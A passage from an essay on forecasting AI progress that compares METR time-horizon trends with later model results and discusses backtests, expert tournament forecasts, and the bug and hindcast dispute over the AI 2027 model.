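| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 9.5 hours | 12 hours |

The seven-month trend's predictions were too low for all four models, and by February 2026 they were too low by a factor of almost four. Uncertainty in the measurements doesn't explain this. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, and even the shortest doubling time in the interval for the long-run trend, 166 days, gives only 4.2 hours. The 3.5-month trend was never off by more than a factor of 1.5.

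Saying that METR predicted the 12 hours would still be too generous. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* forecast that AI would reach tasks that take a month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. The seven-month trend reaches them in 2029, but the 3.5-month trend reaches them in about April 2027, well before that range. METR's main forecast therefore relied on slower growth, and anyone who now credits METR with the faster trend is choosing between the two after seeing the results.

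Even the 3.2-hour prediction contains some hindsight. The 207-day figure comes from a later version of the study, which includes o3. The March 2025 version gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes and a doubling time of about seven months. A forecaster with only those numbers would have predicted about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The measurements also come from a newer task set than the one METR used in March 2025. This matters most for GPT-5. In the original figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, so the two trends predicted 97 and 163 minutes for GPT-5. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, between the two, but in the January 2026 figures it is 214 minutes, above both. A forecaster should therefore state in advance which task set will be used to score the forecast. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes METR's downward correction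 of March 2026, which the other three estimates predate.

METR's 89-day doubling time was not available to forecasters in February 2025. METR published it in January 2026 and calculated it from models released up to November 2025, including most of those in the table. Extrapolating from February 2025 at that rate gives 14.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is misleading because it looks like a good prediction made a year ahead.

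A fair test of the 89-day doubling time has to start with Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model METR had at the time. It then predicts a time horizon of 9.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later. METR's 131-day and 196-day doubling times predict 7.8 and 6.9 hours, respectively. All three predictions are within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours, so this one result can't show which doubling time was right.

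### Backtests of forecasting methods

Real forecasts take months or years to test, so researchers also use backtests. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a trend to the best models of 2023 and 2024 and compares it with the eight leading models that came after. All eight had longer time horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about eight months of progress.

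Eight misses in the same direction may be evidence of only one change. If the pace changed once, around the beginning of 2025, every later model would be above the old line.

Nobody could have made this prediction at the end of 2024, because METR hadn't published any time horizons yet. The backtest uses METR's figures from January 2026, which are lower for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5 than the original ones. The same backtest on the original figures could therefore miss by a noticeably different amount.

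The study also extends the trend since 2023. If that trend continues, by around December 2026 the best models will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working week, and by around September 2027 half of those that take a month. The slower trend since 2019 gives November 2027 and November 2028. The researchers call this an extrapolation, not a forecast, but the dates can still be checked. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and if second-hand reports that it can already finish week-long tasks are right, AI reached the first threshold about three months early.

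Pimpale and colleagues used a backtest to choose a forecasting method and then made predictions with that method, so the backtest can be compared with real results. In February 2025 they compared six ways of predicting how the best models would score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Some methods predict the score directly. Others first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve.

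They tried two measures of ability. One, PC-1, is a statistical summary of a model's results on several benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The backtest sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. It fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

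| Measure of ability used | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the better starting point overall, perhaps because it reflects improved training methods as well as more computing power. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, release date with Elo ratings, because nearly all leading public models had a rating.

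They then predicted scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, they expected 54% for models in a simple scaffold and 87% for the best systems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% in a simple scaffold and 77.6% in an elaborate one. The model came out in November 2025, so these results are a reasonable guide to what was possible by January.

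The prediction for simple scaffolds was therefore about 23 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the backtest. The prediction for the best systems was about 9 points too high, unless another system did much better by January. Pimpale and colleagues expected a better scaffold to add 33 points, but for this model it added less than one.

The backtest gave too little warning of this for two reasons. Some of its test periods were only two months long, while the real forecast was for 11 months ahead. It also used tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, while the forecast was about agents that repair software. The researchers did warn that they had little evidence about longer periods and that reasoning models might improve faster than predicted. The second warning fits what happened with simple scaffolds.

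Some of their other predictions are so uncertain that almost any result would be consistent with them. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Such a wide interval may honestly describe what they knew, but it also means a correct prediction would give little reason to trust the method.

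### What did experts expect?

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence of what people expected than any trend line, because forecasters commit to a probability before they know the outcome. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier tournaments, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups put the chance of this happening by 2025 below 10%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

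One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, since events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. But other experts, including Ryan Greenblatt and METR's Ajeya Cotra, have also underestimated recent progress.

A backcast is of limited use in judging such forecasts. Nobody in the 2022 tournament could have predicted METR's time horizons, because METR hadn't defined them yet. A steep backcast makes it plausible that many people underestimated progress, but it can't show by how much unless they were forecasting the same quantity.

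### The dispute over AI 2027's model

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, by contrast forecast very fast progress. It came with a model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task their best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym then ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. This was a hindcast, though both the physicist and the forecasters called it backcasting.

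The simpler version of the forecast extends METR's 80% time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. It gives a little under half of the weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, even without AI speeding up research. The critic pointed out that this would happen even if today's models had a horizon of a nanosecond.

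The forecasters replied that a much shorter horizon today would also mean slower doublings today, so the whole curve should move to a later date. They also defended the infinite horizon on the grounds that METR measures task length by how long people take, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no limit on its horizon. That is a coherent argument for an infinite horizon at some point, but it doesn't show whether the curve should already be bending upwards in 2025.

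The hindcast revealed a simpler problem with the model's number for how much AI speeds up AI research, where 1 means no effect. The number starts at about 1.1 in early 2025 and reaches 8.5 with a superhuman coder. When the critic ran the model back to 2022, it fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools made researchers much slower than they would have been without AI. That makes no sense, because researchers can ignore tools that don't help.

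The forecasters found a bug in their code. Let x be the share of the way from early 2025 to a superhuman coder, so that x is negative for earlier dates. The published code calculated

speed = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

but they had meant to apply the growth only to the part above 1:

speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

Halfway from the present to a superhuman coder, the published formula gives 3.06 and the intended formula gives 1.87. If we instead go back from the present by a quarter of the full distance, the published formula gives 0.66 and the intended one gives 1.03. The intended formula can't fall below 1, however far back we go.

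Fixing this bug made the forecasters' median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. With the other corrections and improvements they made in response to criticism, the median in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The fix also made the curve with ever-faster doublings match METR's older measurements much better, while the ordinary exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. The forecasters admitted that the good match was largely luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

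They disagreed with the critic about how much these older measurements matter. They think results for models before GPT-3.5 deserve less weight because METR measured them on very short tasks that differ from the rest. This position is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had taken it before seeing which curves those results favoured.

Another part of the dispute shows why a forecast needs to be fixed in advance. Soon after publication, two of the people behind AI 2027 posted a chart on which new OpenAI models fell close to a rising curve, and presented it as early evidence for their forecast. The critic objected that their forecasting model hadn't produced the curve. The forecasters agreed that the curve was a simplified illustration, and later found a bug in it.

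They argue that the real model would have made the evidence look stronger, because its typical path predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the illustration did. They may be right, but they worked this out after the new results were in. If they had published the model's own path along with the scenario, anyone could have checked the new results against it.

### What does a good fit to the past prove?

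A bad fit to the past counts against a model, but a good fit is weak evidence for it, because many different models can fit the same data.

The critic showed this with two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fit METR's measurements almost equally well. By 2030, the time horizon is infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. He then drew six curves, each defensible with plausible arguments about which measurements to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. METR's chart had 11 points at the time, far too few to choose between the curves.

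Probability theory explains why the good fit proves so little. To compare two models, we ask how likely each one made the results:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the results under model A ÷ probability of the results under model B)

If both models fit equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Someone who thought an infinite horizon by 2030 was unlikely compared with the slower curve should think it just as unlikely after seeing the fit. A good fit favors a model only over those that fit worse.

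The fit also means less if the modeller adjusted the curve until it matched. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any past data, so a good fit was likely from the start. This is why Epoch AI compared its candidate curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them.

A bad fit is more informative, but it doesn't always mean the main idea is wrong. In AI 2027's case, much of the problem was a coding error, and ever-faster doublings fitted better once the forecasters fixed the error. A model may also be meant for a shorter period. Someone who thinks reasoning models changed the pace in 2024 doesn't need a curve that fits GPT-2, but they do need to explain why the change happened then.

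Running a model backwards is still worth doing before publishing it, since it takes little time and can reveal serious mistakes. To choose between models that pass, researchers need results from after they finalized the models. METR's two trends both passed through Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and researchers needed another year of new AI models to see that the faster trend was more accurate.
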